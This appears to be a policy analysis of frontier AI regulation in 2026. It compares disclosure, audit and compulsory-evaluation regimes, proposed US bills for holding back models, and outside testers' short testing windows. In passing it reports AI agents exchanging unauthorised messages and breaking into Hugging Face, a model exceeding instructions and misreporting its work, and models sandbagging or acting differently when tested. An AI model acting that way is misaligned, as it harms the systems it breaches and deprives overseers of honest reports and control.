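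A California Assembly analysis called the bill "very light-touch". *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) defends this approach as a way to collect evidence before lawmakers commit to rules that may soon be out of date. It also recommends that California get better at evaluating models and make sure the government hears enough about serious incidents. The argument is persuasive for a first law, but disclosure produces good evidence only if someone can check it.

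### Auditors, New York and Illinois

Crowell & Moring report that in autumn 2026 California signed laws creating a process to validate AI auditors. The state's two bills on the subject were SB 813 and AB 1405. As first proposed in 2025, SB 813 would have let the state designate private bodies to certify AI models and given certified developers some protection in lawsuits. AB 1405 would have required auditors to enrol with a state agency and given people a way to report auditors' misconduct. Neither proposal would by itself have required developers to commission audits, but both matter because requiring audits would achieve little if anyone could call themselves an auditor.

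New York's RAISE Act closely resembles SB 53. It uses similar size thresholds and requires large developers to publish a safety framework, but gives them only 72 hours to report an incident. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 was much stricter and would have prohibited the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor's amendments removed that prohibition, so the law that takes effect in January 2027 cannot be used to block a model's release.

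Illinois's SB 315 goes further than either in one respect. It will require developers to have annual independent compliance audits from 2028, according to Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie. Such an audit normally checks whether a company followed the law and its own policy, but not whether the policy was good enough. An annual audit may also come after a developer has released several newer models, given that OpenAI released two flagship models between September and November 2026.

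### Compulsory evaluation in the European Union

The EU's AI Act has much stronger requirements. Its strictest duties for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk", and it presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. These duties cover all developers who offer such models in the EU, wherever they are based, and open models are not exempt.

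Article 55 requires the developer to evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, and to assess and reduce its systemic risks. The developer must also protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. These duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025. Developers of models that were already on the market have until August 2027.

The details of the EU AI Act's rules are in the safety and security chapter of a Code of Practice published in July 2025. Signing the code is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign must show by other means that it complies with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, and Meta refused. The chapter covers cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Signatories set their own levels of acceptable risk, but they commit to continuing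 a model's development, release or use only if its risks stay within those levels.

A signatory must have qualified independent evaluators test the model for each of these risks, unless the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already been through the process. The signatory may also proceed without them if it searched early and found nobody suitable, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty. The first exception has the same weakness as the relative assessments described earlier. The second will apply less often if more qualified evaluators enter the field.

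Evaluators must have adequate time, access, information and computing power, and testers must try to rule out both weak elicitation and deliberate underperformance by the model. "Adequate" leaves a lot of room for argument, since a few days of API access may be enough to test short answers but not long-running agents.

The Code also requires retesting. Signatories carry out lighter tests at set points during a model's life and a full assessment before they put it on the market. They send the results to the AI Office, a unit of the European Commission, in a report that explains why the risks are acceptable. They must update the report if something undermines that explanation, and at least every six months for their most capable models, with some exceptions. Only the regulator sees most of the report, so European officials may know more about a model than California's disclosure law reveals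 to the public.

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and require access to the model through an API or its source code. If it finds a serious and substantiated systemic risk, it can require the developer to reduce that risk. It can also restrict a model's availability, or order its withdrawal or recall. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

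The Act's main gap is the period before a model reaches the market. A developer doesn't need the Commission's approval to launch, so a dangerous model could be in use before officials have finished evaluating it. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also leaves out models used only for research and development before they reach the market. The research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack may therefore have been outside these rules. SB 53's summaries of internal risk, by contrast, are meant to cover that kind of model.

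### Britain and China

Britain has no law that makes frontier developers test their models. Its AI Security Institute, one of the most capable public testers, tests models by agreement with their developers. Britain has almost no legal power to act on the results, so developers can ignore them, although published results may embarrass a developer.

Interim measures that took effect in China in August 2023 require companies to complete a security assessment and file details with the authorities before offering the public a generative AI service capable of influencing opinion. Under technical guidance from 2024, human reviewers must check the answers to at least 1,000 test questions, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The tests mainly cover political content, discrimination and other unlawful output, and the 90% standard would be far too loose for a rare catastrophic failure.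 The measures do not cover models that a company develops but does not offer to the Chinese public.

### Which rules can stop a release

The EU and China can stop a release under their AI rules. China can do so before launch, mainly because of the content a service might produce. The EU can restrict or withdraw a model because of its systemic risks, but does not require approval before release. Executive Order 14409, the Accord, SB 53, the RAISE Act, SB 315 and Britain's testing arrangements provide no power to stop a release.

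Yet in 2026 the US government used export law to take a frontier model off the market. On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter forbidding it to give foreign nationals access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 without a licence. Anthropic withdrew both models for everyone. According to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, the government apparently acted because of a report from Amazon that someone had got around the models' protections, and it used no formal test or agreed threshold. Anthropic later strengthened security with the government's help and restored access.

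The legal basis is doubtful. Export rules treat releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export. The *Harvard Law Review*'s *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that someone who sends a prompt and reads the reply never sees the model's weights or code, so the company has released no technology to them. The government could answer that people can copy some of a model's abilities by training another model on its replies. The essay counters that people can also reverse-engineer software from the version a computer runs, and the rules don't count sharing that version as that kind of export.

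Two weeks after the letter, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to selected partners, saying the government had requested this. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the threat of export controls has made the voluntary scheme voluntary "in name only". The think tank is a critic of the administration, but OpenAI's statement supports its claim. But a licensing system would normally have a published standard, a deadline for the decision and a way to appeal. Developers under this pressure have none of these, so they cannot prepare by testing their models against a known requirement. Bills now before Congress would create clearer powers.

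| Regime | Models covered | Tests, and who does them | When | After a bad result | Can it stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 (voluntary) | Closed models above a classified cyber threshold | Government cyber tests, if the developer agrees | Up to 30 days before trusted partners get the model | No set consequence | No |
| White House Accord (voluntary) | Those of six companies | The company's own monitoring, checked by an auditor it hires | Auditor due by 31 December 2026 | The company fixes the fault, overseen by its board | No |
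| California's SB 53 (disclosure) | Over 10^26 operations | The developer's choice of tests | Report before release; regular summaries on internal use | The developer follows its own policy or risks a penalty | No |
| New York's RAISE Act (disclosure) | Similar to SB 53 | The developer's choice of tests | From 1 January 2027 | As in California, with higher penalties for repeat violations | No |
| Illinois' SB 315 (audit) | Those of frontier developers | Independent compliance audit | Every year from 2028 | The auditor reports the failure to comply | No |
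| EU AI Act and Code (compulsory evaluation) | Presumed above 10^25 operations | The developer's tests and, under the Code, outside evaluation | Before release and throughout the model's life | Required fixes, restriction, recall or fines | Yes, but without approval beforehand |
| China's interim measures (compulsory assessment) | Public services that can influence opinion | Security assessment, mainly of content | Before public launch | The service cannot launch | Yes |
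| UK testing (voluntary) | Those developers agree to submit | AI Security Institute | By agreement | The developer decides | No |

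## Proposed rules that could hold back a model

No American statute gives the government a set procedure for holding back a dangerous AI model. When the Commerce Department wanted two Anthropic models off the market in June 2026, it used export law. Several proposals from the second half of the year would create such a procedure, but none had become law by early December.

The most concrete proposal is the American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer (a New Jersey Democrat) and Mike Lawler (a New York Republican) introduced on 10 November. The trade publication MeriTalk reports that the bill would require developers to let the NSA examine a powerful model before release and to hand over information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans. Developers could generally release the model only after carrying out the NSA's recommendations.

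Anthropic has drafted its own federal bill and shared it with members of Congress. *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a summary by the law firm Baker Botts, describes a much narrower power, under which the government could stop a model only by persuading a federal judge that the model threatened a catastrophe.

On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined five principles for legislation that go well beyond his company's draft. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) sets them out. Developers would assess the risks before training, using or releasing a new frontier model. A government agency, or a third party it had approved, would test and audit the models. Independent evaluators would work inside the companies. Developers would have to wait before using a new model to help build its successor. The safety standards for a model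 would rise with its abilities.

California published an 85-page report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, on 18 November. Its main recommendations are safety standards set by the state, mandatory independent testing, and a power to order an emergency shutdown, according to the state's announcement, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026). *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a short, unsigned outline from November, proposes that federal agencies grade models on a common hazard scale and place examiners inside AI companies.

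| Proposal | What triggers a check | Who tests, and for how long | Ground for holding a model back | Who decides | If the tester is late |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American AI Security Act | Release or substantial modification of a covered model | NSA; 30 days, with one possible extension of 30 | The developer has not carried out the NSA's recommendations | NSA, under Commerce Department rules | The developer may release the model |
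| Anthropic's draft bill | Regular reviews of the largest developers | The developer and registered outside evaluators | Near-term risk of over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | The model stays available unless the judge halts it |
| Amodei's principles | Start of training, internal use or release | A government agency or approved third party | Unacceptable risk, or safeguards too weak for the model's abilities | A public authority | No deadline reported |
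| California's report | Every stage from training to deployment | Independent verifiers | An emergency, for a shutdown order | The state | No deadline in the state's announcement |
| Hazard-scale framework | The model's hazard level | Federal examiners inside the company, continuously | Safeguards too weak for the hazard level | Not specified | No deadline to miss |

### What brings a model under the rules

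The American AI Security Act leaves the definition of a covered model to the Commerce Department, which would write it with the Defense Department and the NSA. Officials could update the definition as the technology changed, but Congress would vote on the bill without knowing which models it covered.

Anthropic's June framework, on which its draft builds, would apply only to makers of very large models. According to Baker Botts, it would cover only those with yearly AI revenue above $500 million or yearly spending on AI research above $1 billion. Officials can check those figures without testing a model, but they are a poor guide to danger. In Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026), the computer scientist Stephen Casper predicts that a very large AI-enabled terrorist attack would probably involve an open-weight model or a closed model with poor safeguards.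 The maker of such a model could easily fall below Anthropic's financial thresholds.

The hazard scale would grade models rather than companies. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, the Energy Department's laboratories, and the defence, intelligence and health agencies would define levels for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattack and loss of control. They would set required safeguards for each level, check the levels against real incidents, and publish them within six months. The scale is based on the Energy Department's categories for nuclear facilities and the biosafety levels for laboratories that work with germs.

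Those older scales depend on facts that are easier to establish. The Energy Department sorts its nuclear facilities largely by how much radioactive material they hold, which inspectors can measure. A biosafety level depends on facts such as how the organism spreads and whether a treatment exists. An AI model's level would depend on tests that can understate its abilities, and better tools could raise the true level after release. A government scale would still fix one fault in the companies' own policies, because a developer could not rewrite the levels when its model was about to reach one.

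OpenAI suggested another trigger on the same day as Amodei's essay. According to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, want industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass people. The first limit would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. Altman and Brockman propose comparing models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text. A model with a perplexity of 8 is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between eight equally likely continuations.

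Perplexity takes little compute to calculate during training, so a limit based on it could apply before the model is finished. But reinforcement learning can make a model better at breaking into networks without making it better at predicting ordinary text, so OpenAI wants to combine perplexity with other evaluations.

### Who would do the testing

Gottheimer wants the government to test models itself. He argues that outside organisations can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace a government review. The NSA is a natural choice for reviewing cyberattack risks because its staff find and exploit software flaws. The bill would also have it review chemical and biological weapons risks, which are further from its expertise. The hazard-scale framework handles this better because it lets health agencies and the Energy Department's laboratories help set the levels.

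The NSA would also have mixed motives in judging when others may have a model, because it would like to use the flaws the model finds. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* points out that the government's existing early-access scheme could give it a head start in offensive hacking as well as in defence.

California would use private verifiers under public supervision. The Los Angeles Times' *Newsom arrives in D.C. with an AI plan* reports that the state wants auditors to produce accurate risk assessments instead of "regulatory theater". The state's expert panel suggested licensing auditors and perhaps assigning them to developers, which would help them do that. Anthropic's draft requires evaluators to register with the Commerce Department, which is weaker than licensing if they don't have to prove their competence to register.

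Federal examiners inside a company would have full access to its facilities and models, and would review safeguards while the company was still building a model. The framework compares them to the Defense Department staff who work in weapons factories and to federal examiners at banks and nuclear plants. A company could not decline to invite them back, which would give them a big advantage over METR and Apollo Research. An examiner at OpenAI in May 2026 might have heard that agents were exchanging unauthorised messages, two months before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

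### When the clock runs out

Under the American AI Security Act, the NSA could take at most 60 days to review a model. That is just long enough for an eight-week laboratory trial with novices, if the agency has already recruited the participants. If the government hasn't finished the review by then, the developer may release the model.

This rule gives the NSA a reason to hurry and protects developers from an agency that never answers. It would also let models through unexamined if the NSA were understaffed. Google released four Gemini 4 frontier models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). If five companies kept up that pace and every model needed a review, the NSA would have about 17 reviews open at any time, or about 34 if it always took the extension.

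American drug law once had a similar rule. Under the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938, a company could sell a new drug 60 days after applying, unless the government objected or postponed the date. In 1960 and 1961, a Food and Drug Administration reviewer named Frances Kelsey kept thalidomide off the American market by repeatedly finding the application incomplete, which restarted the 60-day period. The drug caused severe birth defects in thousands of children elsewhere. In 1962 Congress ended automatic approval, so companies had to wait for the agency to approve a new drug before selling it.

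Requiring NSA approval would make the AI bill stricter, but an understaffed agency could then hold up every model for months. Congress could instead count the review period only from the day the NSA has a complete file. It could also allow release to selected users, but not to everyone, if the NSA misses the deadline.

In its description of Anthropic's draft, Baker Botts mentions no waiting period before a model's release. Outside evaluators would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department about an imminent danger, and customers could be using the model in the meantime.

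### What would justify holding a model back

Anthropic's draft sets the strictest test for holding back a model. The government would have to show a foreseeable, near-term risk that the model would kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The harm would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control. Only the Commerce Department could act, by asking a federal judge in Washington to halt the model, and the draft would bar every other federal agency from suspending it.

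Casper says some existing frontier AI laws use these two figures to define a critical risk or incident. In California's law, that kind of definition determines what a company must assess and report, which is a small burden. Anthropic's draft would use the figures to determine when the government may intervene at all.

Much would depend on how a judge read "near-term risk". Suppose one model has a 90% chance of causing an attack that kills 60 people within a year, and another has a 1% chance of causing a pandemic that kills a million. The expected deaths are 54 for the first model and 10,000 for the second. A judge who took the phrase to mean that the harm must be likely would halt the first model and leave the second on the market.

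The Hugging Face breach would have been a difficult case under this standard. Baker Botts notes that none of the incidents disclosed so far has caused widespread deaths or damage above $1 billion. The Commerce Department could have argued that the agents might do worse next time, because the draft covers risk as well as past harm. But the department would have had to prove this quickly, and OpenAI held most of the evidence.

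Anthropic understandably wants a high bar for holding back a model, with a judge's approval required. Export controls in June forced the company to withdraw two models, and *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) recounts that members of both parties demanded to know the legal basis. The Commerce Department had dropped the controls by the end of the month. Requiring a judge's approval would make such an episode less likely, but Congress could do that and still set a lower bar.

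The American AI Security Act is more flexible, because the NSA could recommend a change, such as restricting one function, while a judge might have to halt the whole model. But a developer could not know beforehand what the NSA would ask for. The reviews would cover serious cyber threats and chemical, biological and radiological weapons, so a model that tended to exceed its instructions and misreport its work, as GPT-6.1 Astra did, could pass if it was not also dangerous in one of those areas. Anthropic's draft at least covers a model that escapes its developer's control.

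Amodei's principles would let an authority hold back a model if it posed a risk that society cannot accept, or if its safeguards fell short of the standard for its level of ability. The first rule leaves a great deal to judgment. Officials could apply the second more consistently, because they would only have to check whether the required protections were in place and worked, without predicting a disaster.

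OpenAI's own policy proposal in June gave nobody the power to block a release. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that even the proposal's evaluator could not do so. It adds that policymakers still have to build most of what such a scheme needs, including threshold definitions and institutions to assess models. They would have to do the same for the other proposals.

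### One model under three sets of rules

A hypothetical model can take over most weakly defended company networks and find new flaws in web browsers, but is little help to a novice in a biology laboratory. Its developer has trained it to refuse requests to help with attacks, but testers get past the refusals in 5% of attempts. The developer wants to release it on 1 March.

Under the American AI Security Act, the NSA receives the model on 1 March and has until 31 March to review it, or 30 April with the extension. If it recommends limiting the advanced cyber functions to approved defenders, customers get a restricted version some time in April or May. If the NSA misses the final deadline, customers can get the developer's original version.

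Under Anthropic's draft, the developer publishes its safety report and releases the model on 1 March. Two weeks later, an outside evaluator decides that the 5% gap is an imminent danger and reports it within 72 hours. The Commerce Department then has to convince a judge that a billion-dollar attack is a near-term risk. The developer replies that it has added a filter, that its rivals sell models nearly as capable, and that nobody has suffered serious harm. Unless the government can point to someone planning an attack, the model probably stays on sale.

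Under the hazard scale, the model rates high for cyberattack and low for biological weapons. Examiners have worked inside the company throughout training, so they have already checked how it protects the weights from theft and monitors internal use. If the scale requires limits on the cyber functions, the company can have them ready by 1 March. But this depends on someone having the power to enforce the scale, and the framework doesn't specify who.

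On 1 March, customers therefore cannot use the model under the first regime, can use the developer's full version under the second, and can use only a restricted version under the third. The model's weakness in biology does not exempt it under any of them, since one dangerous ability is enough for the rules to apply. But under the hazard scale, the developer would not have to add strict biology filters, which can also block legitimate researchers, because the model is weak in that area.

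### The comparison with drugs and aircraft

In June, Amodei argued that frontier models should go through rigorous testing and auditing, as cars, aircraft and drugs do, and that the government should block or reverse the release of any model that fails (Axios, *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, 2026). A former safety lead at OpenAI instead compares AI to nuclear power plants, calling for "layers of redundancy and careful, time-consuming planning" before a release (Chen, *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*, 2026).

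These comparisons are useful, but drug and aircraft regulators know much more about their products than AI testers do. A drug company asks for approval of a particular substance, at a stated dose, for patients with a stated illness. It can run its trial on similar patients, and the substance stays the same after approval. Aircraft engineers can calculate how much load a wing will bear and test whether they were right. They also know the speeds and weights at which the aircraft will fly.

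A frontier model has no single use, so a regulator can't weigh its benefits and risks as it would for a cancer drug. Testers can't predict the model's behaviour from its design. Users will attach it to tools that did not exist during the tests, and some will try to make it do harm. Unlike drugs, some models also behave differently when they recognise a test. According to Semafor, there is therefore little expectation that anyone can truly certify an AI model as safe.

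Supporters of approval can answer that aviation and drug regulators did not start out with all this knowledge either. Semafor notes that flying was very dangerous in the 1920s and became safe through decades of regulation and scientific progress. In 1938 Congress required companies to show that new drugs were safe, but it did not require proof that they worked until 1962. On this view, requiring evidence makes companies develop better ways to produce it.

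This answer's weak point is that aviation learned largely from crashes, each of which killed a limited number of people. Semafor notes that if the worst fears about losing control of AI are right, AI would be the first technology where people can't rely on learning from disasters. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, warned that research alone could take decades to produce the mature understanding of AI risk that such methods need. He suggested that companies adopt rough safety practices early and keep revising them, and that policymakers encourage this instead of writing detailed rules or waiting.

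That is good advice for the content of the standards, which will certainly need revision, but it is a less convincing argument against letting anyone outside the company refuse a release. A regulator that cannot prove a model safe can still reject one that has failed in a known way, such as a model whose protections testers defeat in an afternoon. AI also has some practical advantages over drugs, since testers can run thousands of copies of a model at once and a developer can withdraw a closed model from all its customers within hours.

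Drug regulation also allows for more than a single yes or no. A doctor can prescribe a medicine that would be too dangerous to sell in a supermarket, because the doctor controls who gets it and watches for side effects. A limited release similarly lets a developer control who uses a model's riskiest functions and watch for problems. An approval system for AI would therefore make more sense if it approved particular functions for particular users and required the developer to keep reporting problems afterwards.

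### Those who think testing is not enough

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. Common Dreams (2026) reports that the bill would permanently ban AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities and pause advanced AI development until comprehensive federal regulation is in place. Sanders argued that someone racing towards a cliff should brake, not just "ease up on the gas pedal".

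Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, which studies how AI may develop, argue on technical grounds that relying on tests to judge models one at a time will fail, because nobody can reliably determine how dangerous a model may become. A regulator, they say, would then be endorsing companies that continued to do dangerous things.

This argument is strong against treating a pass as proof of safety, especially for models that may recognise tests, but weaker against having the tests, which have already found real dangers. A permanent ban would also need its own test to establish when a model had surpassed people. The pause would avoid that problem by stopping advanced development in general, but people would lose whatever good the delayed models would have done.

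Recursive self-improvement is hard to define, which is a problem for any limit on it. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, asks whether a ban would cover a coding agent that improves part of a training process, or one that runs experiments and picks the best results. California's proposed cap would need a definition that settles both cases.

Amodei thinks stopping or pausing AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. thezvi responds that Amodei should say whether he would support a pause if every relevant country joined it. His answer would show how much of the disagreement is about whether a pause could work and how much is about whether it would be good.

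Others would give no one the power to block releases. Hyperdimensional's *Be It Enacted*, from October 2025, proposed that large developers disclose how they test for and reduce serious risks, while courts dealt with actual harm under ordinary liability law. California is already trying something like the liability part. The Los Angeles Times reports that the state's attorney general sued OpenAI in November, alleging that the company had endangered the public by testing advanced models without adequate safeguards. Liability gives companies a reason to be careful, but a court can award compensation only after someone has suffered harm, and a pandemic could cost far more than any company could pay. Amodei wants to keep liability and add regulation, which seems right for harms of that size.

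### The charge that companies are writing their own rules

Regulatory capture means a regulator comes to serve the companies it is supposed to control. Critics make two nearly opposite versions of this charge against Anthropic.

According to Freedom Bunker, Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, argues that only companies with large legal teams could handle the rules, so the leading companies would write them and shut everyone else out. Anthropic's framework partly addresses this because its financial thresholds would exempt start-ups until they were large. Brundage and colleagues estimate that a moderately deep audit costs $1 million or more, which is at least 0.2% of revenue for a company earning $500 million. The leading companies could still shape the technical standards, for example by favouring tests that suit their own models.

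Charlie Bullock of the policy group LawAI fears that the rules would be too easy on Anthropic. He liked Amodei's essay but pointed out that the company's lobbyists have promoted only one federal bill, its own draft, which contains little of what the essay recommends. The draft would override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, whereas Amodei wants federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed. Amodei also wants an authority to be able to block training and internal use whenever a model's safeguards fall below the required standard.

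The gap is real, and Anthropic's lobbying is better evidence of what the company will accept than an essay is. But the essay is newer than the draft, and Amodei has promised to make passing his principles one of his top priorities. To find out what Anthropic will accept, Bullock suggests that someone write the strong bill the essay describes and that the company then say publicly whether it supports it.

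A company can also comply with a rule without giving regulators much useful information. thezvi notes that Anthropic wrote a safety framework to satisfy California's law and kept its *Responsible Scaling Policy* as a separate document. He wants Amodei to explain how the tests and audits would have real consequences.

The most direct protection is to stop companies from setting the standards. In September, a coalition that included Consumer Reports and Common Sense Media asked the Senate to let the government set binding safety standards and to require independent audits. The letter, published by the advocacy group ARI (2026), also asked Congress not to replace strong state laws with weaker federal ones. The government would still need technical advice from the companies, because they know the most about their models. It could publish that advice so outsiders could see whose suggestions ended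 up in the rules.

### Who would control the regulator

Le Pogam also complains that Amodei writes at length about keeping AI under control but proposes nothing to control the officials who could shut it down. Lorica, who is generally cautious about new regulation, likewise asks who would set the criteria and decide that a model was safe enough.

The proposals contain some limits. Anthropic's draft requires a judge, and the American AI Security Act sets a deadline. The hazard-scale framework confines examiners to national security and keeps them out of content moderation and business decisions. Amodei wants officials to follow clear procedures. But the NSA works largely in secret, and a developer may struggle to challenge a recommendation based on classified evidence. Emergency shutdown orders would also need a quick appeal process, because a mistaken order could cut off hospitals and other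 customers that depend on the model.

The export controls of June 2026 weaken the case for leaving these powers out of the law. As long as officials can use export controls to take a model off the market, a law that requires them to give reasons and meet a deadline could give developers more protection than they have now.

### What could pass

All these proposals are at an early stage. The American AI Security Act is before the House Energy and Commerce Committee and the House Intelligence Committee. Anthropic's draft was still private in early November, and Amodei's principles, California's report and the hazard-scale framework are not bills. The present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it has not passed will lapse. Gottheimer and Lawler would then have to reintroduce their bill, and Sanders and Casar would have to reintroduce theirs.

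Other bills face the same deadline. *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes a July bill that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a discussion draft in June, would require audits twice a year and fine companies up to $1 million a day for breaking its rules. It would also stop states from regulating the development of AI models for three years. Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, published principles in October that include a federal role in testing (Roll Call, *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*, 2026).

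Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so Democrats would need four Republicans to join them, which is plausible because several Republican senators already want action on AI. President Trump is the bigger obstacle. *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that he has bristled at anything that might hinder the industry. If every member votes, overriding a veto takes 67 senators and 290 representatives, so Democrats would need 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives.

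Wiblin argues in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that a strong standalone AI bill would struggle to become law. He sees better prospects for narrower measures, such as protecting whistleblowers, reporting incidents to Congress and perhaps a kill switch. Congress could also attach AI rules to a bill it has to pass, which the president would find harder to veto. A kill switch would let the government react to a dangerous model, but it would not by itself require anyone to test the model first.

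States may act sooner, since Democrats won full control of six more state governments in November. Governor Newsom has offered California's report as a template for federal regulation. He leaves office in January, so his successor and the legislature will decide whether to turn the report's recommendations into state law.

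## What longer checks cost, and how the delay can be cut

Stricter checks usually take longer, and outside testers get little time now. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the blogger miclchen, lists how long testers had, based on what companies and testers had made public up to April 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 did the research and a person checked only some of it, so any single entry could be wrong.

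| Model | Launch | Outside tester | Reported time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | Red-teamers working for OpenAI | About 2.5 months, inferred from dates |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | About a week |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | 15 days to three weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | Less than a week |
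| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | Two weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

In April 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had cut the time it allowed for safety testing from months to days, according to Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* says testers had six months for GPT-4 and only days for o3. METR, however, had two to three weeks on o3, perhaps because access differed between testers. One unnamed source cited by Windows Central said testers found dangerous abilities in GPT-4 only two months into their work. A one-week test might have missed them, although today's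 testers start with better tools.

OpenAI replied that automation had made its testing more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, who led its safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

Most testing windows since autumn 2024 have lasted between one and three weeks, with no steady decline, and the big drop came earlier. But the shortest window listed for a government tester is also the latest, and in July 2026 some testers told Axios that they were getting days instead of the weeks they used to get. In September, Anthropic declined to let the UK institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, according to Ticong (2026) in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*.

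The European Union's code of practice describes at least 20 business days of testing as appropriate for most systemic risks and evaluation methods. Only the GPT-4o window in the table was clearly that long.

Short testing windows have already kept outside testers from reaching conclusions. Apollo Research received its first version of Claude Opus 4.6 twelve days before the launch and a second version two days later. It expected the experiments it needed to take a long time to develop, so it gave no formal assessment. With GPT-5.5, the UK institute could not properly test whether the final protections against cyber misuse worked, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). Outsiders had to rely on OpenAI's statement that its own testers had confirmed the protections worked.

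### A month in a fast race

The EU's 20 business days and the 30 days in President Trump's executive order are both about a month. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score, and its 2026 data insight on GPT-4's lead reports that the top-ranked model changes about every seven weeks. A 30-day hold would therefore take up about 60% of the time a leading model typically stays in first place. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) puts open models about 120 days behind the best closed models, so the same hold would equal a quarter of that gap.

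A hold usually sets a company back less than these comparisons suggest. Companies prepare servers, prices and documentation before a launch, so a check that runs alongside this work delays the release by less than the check's full length. The index also ranks models by their scores after release, so a company whose best model is unreleased may have a longer lead than its ranking suggests. And if every developer has to wait a month, they may still release their models in the same order.

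The four-month gap also limits what a hold can achieve. If an open model with similar abilities appears four months later, no company can withdraw it, so defenders have until then to fix the software flaws it could find. If a developer spends one of those months testing in private, defenders have three months left, unless the developer gives them early access.

### What a day of delay costs

While a new model is on hold, the people who would have used it go without its improvements over the old one. Someone who wants help with a letter loses almost nothing, but a hospital's security team may lose a good deal if the new model would have found a flaw that attackers are about to exploit.

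Slower medical research could be the largest loss from longer checks. If a treatment would save 120,000 lives a year, getting it a month later means 10,000 more deaths. But delaying a model by a month delays the treatment by a month only if researchers are waiting for the model at every stage. Laboratory work and clinical trials take years, and for much of that time a better model would not speed them up. Even so, Amodei, a former biologist who went into AI hoping to speed up cures, counts the benefits among his reasons for refusing to stop development altogether.

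The developer loses sales while a release is delayed. A company with $73 billion in yearly revenue takes in $200 million a day, so if a new model would raise that by a tenth, each day of delay costs $20 million. Some of this money is only postponed, because some customers will wait and buy the model later. The company loses the money for good if customers go to a competitor, or if the next model replaces this one on a fixed date, because the delay then shortens the time this one is on sale.

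An unexpected delay does more harm than a planned one. When export controls took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 off the market in June, customers who had built products on them lost access for several weeks, according to Fortune (2026). A company that knows months ahead that a check will take 30 days can schedule around it, and so can its customers.

Investors may be more patient than developers fear. Anthropic's shares were trading about 8% higher on the day Amodei announced a delay of at least six weeks to the company's next model, according to The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026). But the company had been on the stock market for less than two weeks and AI shares were volatile, so one day's rise is weak evidence of how investors view delays.

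### How long it is worth waiting

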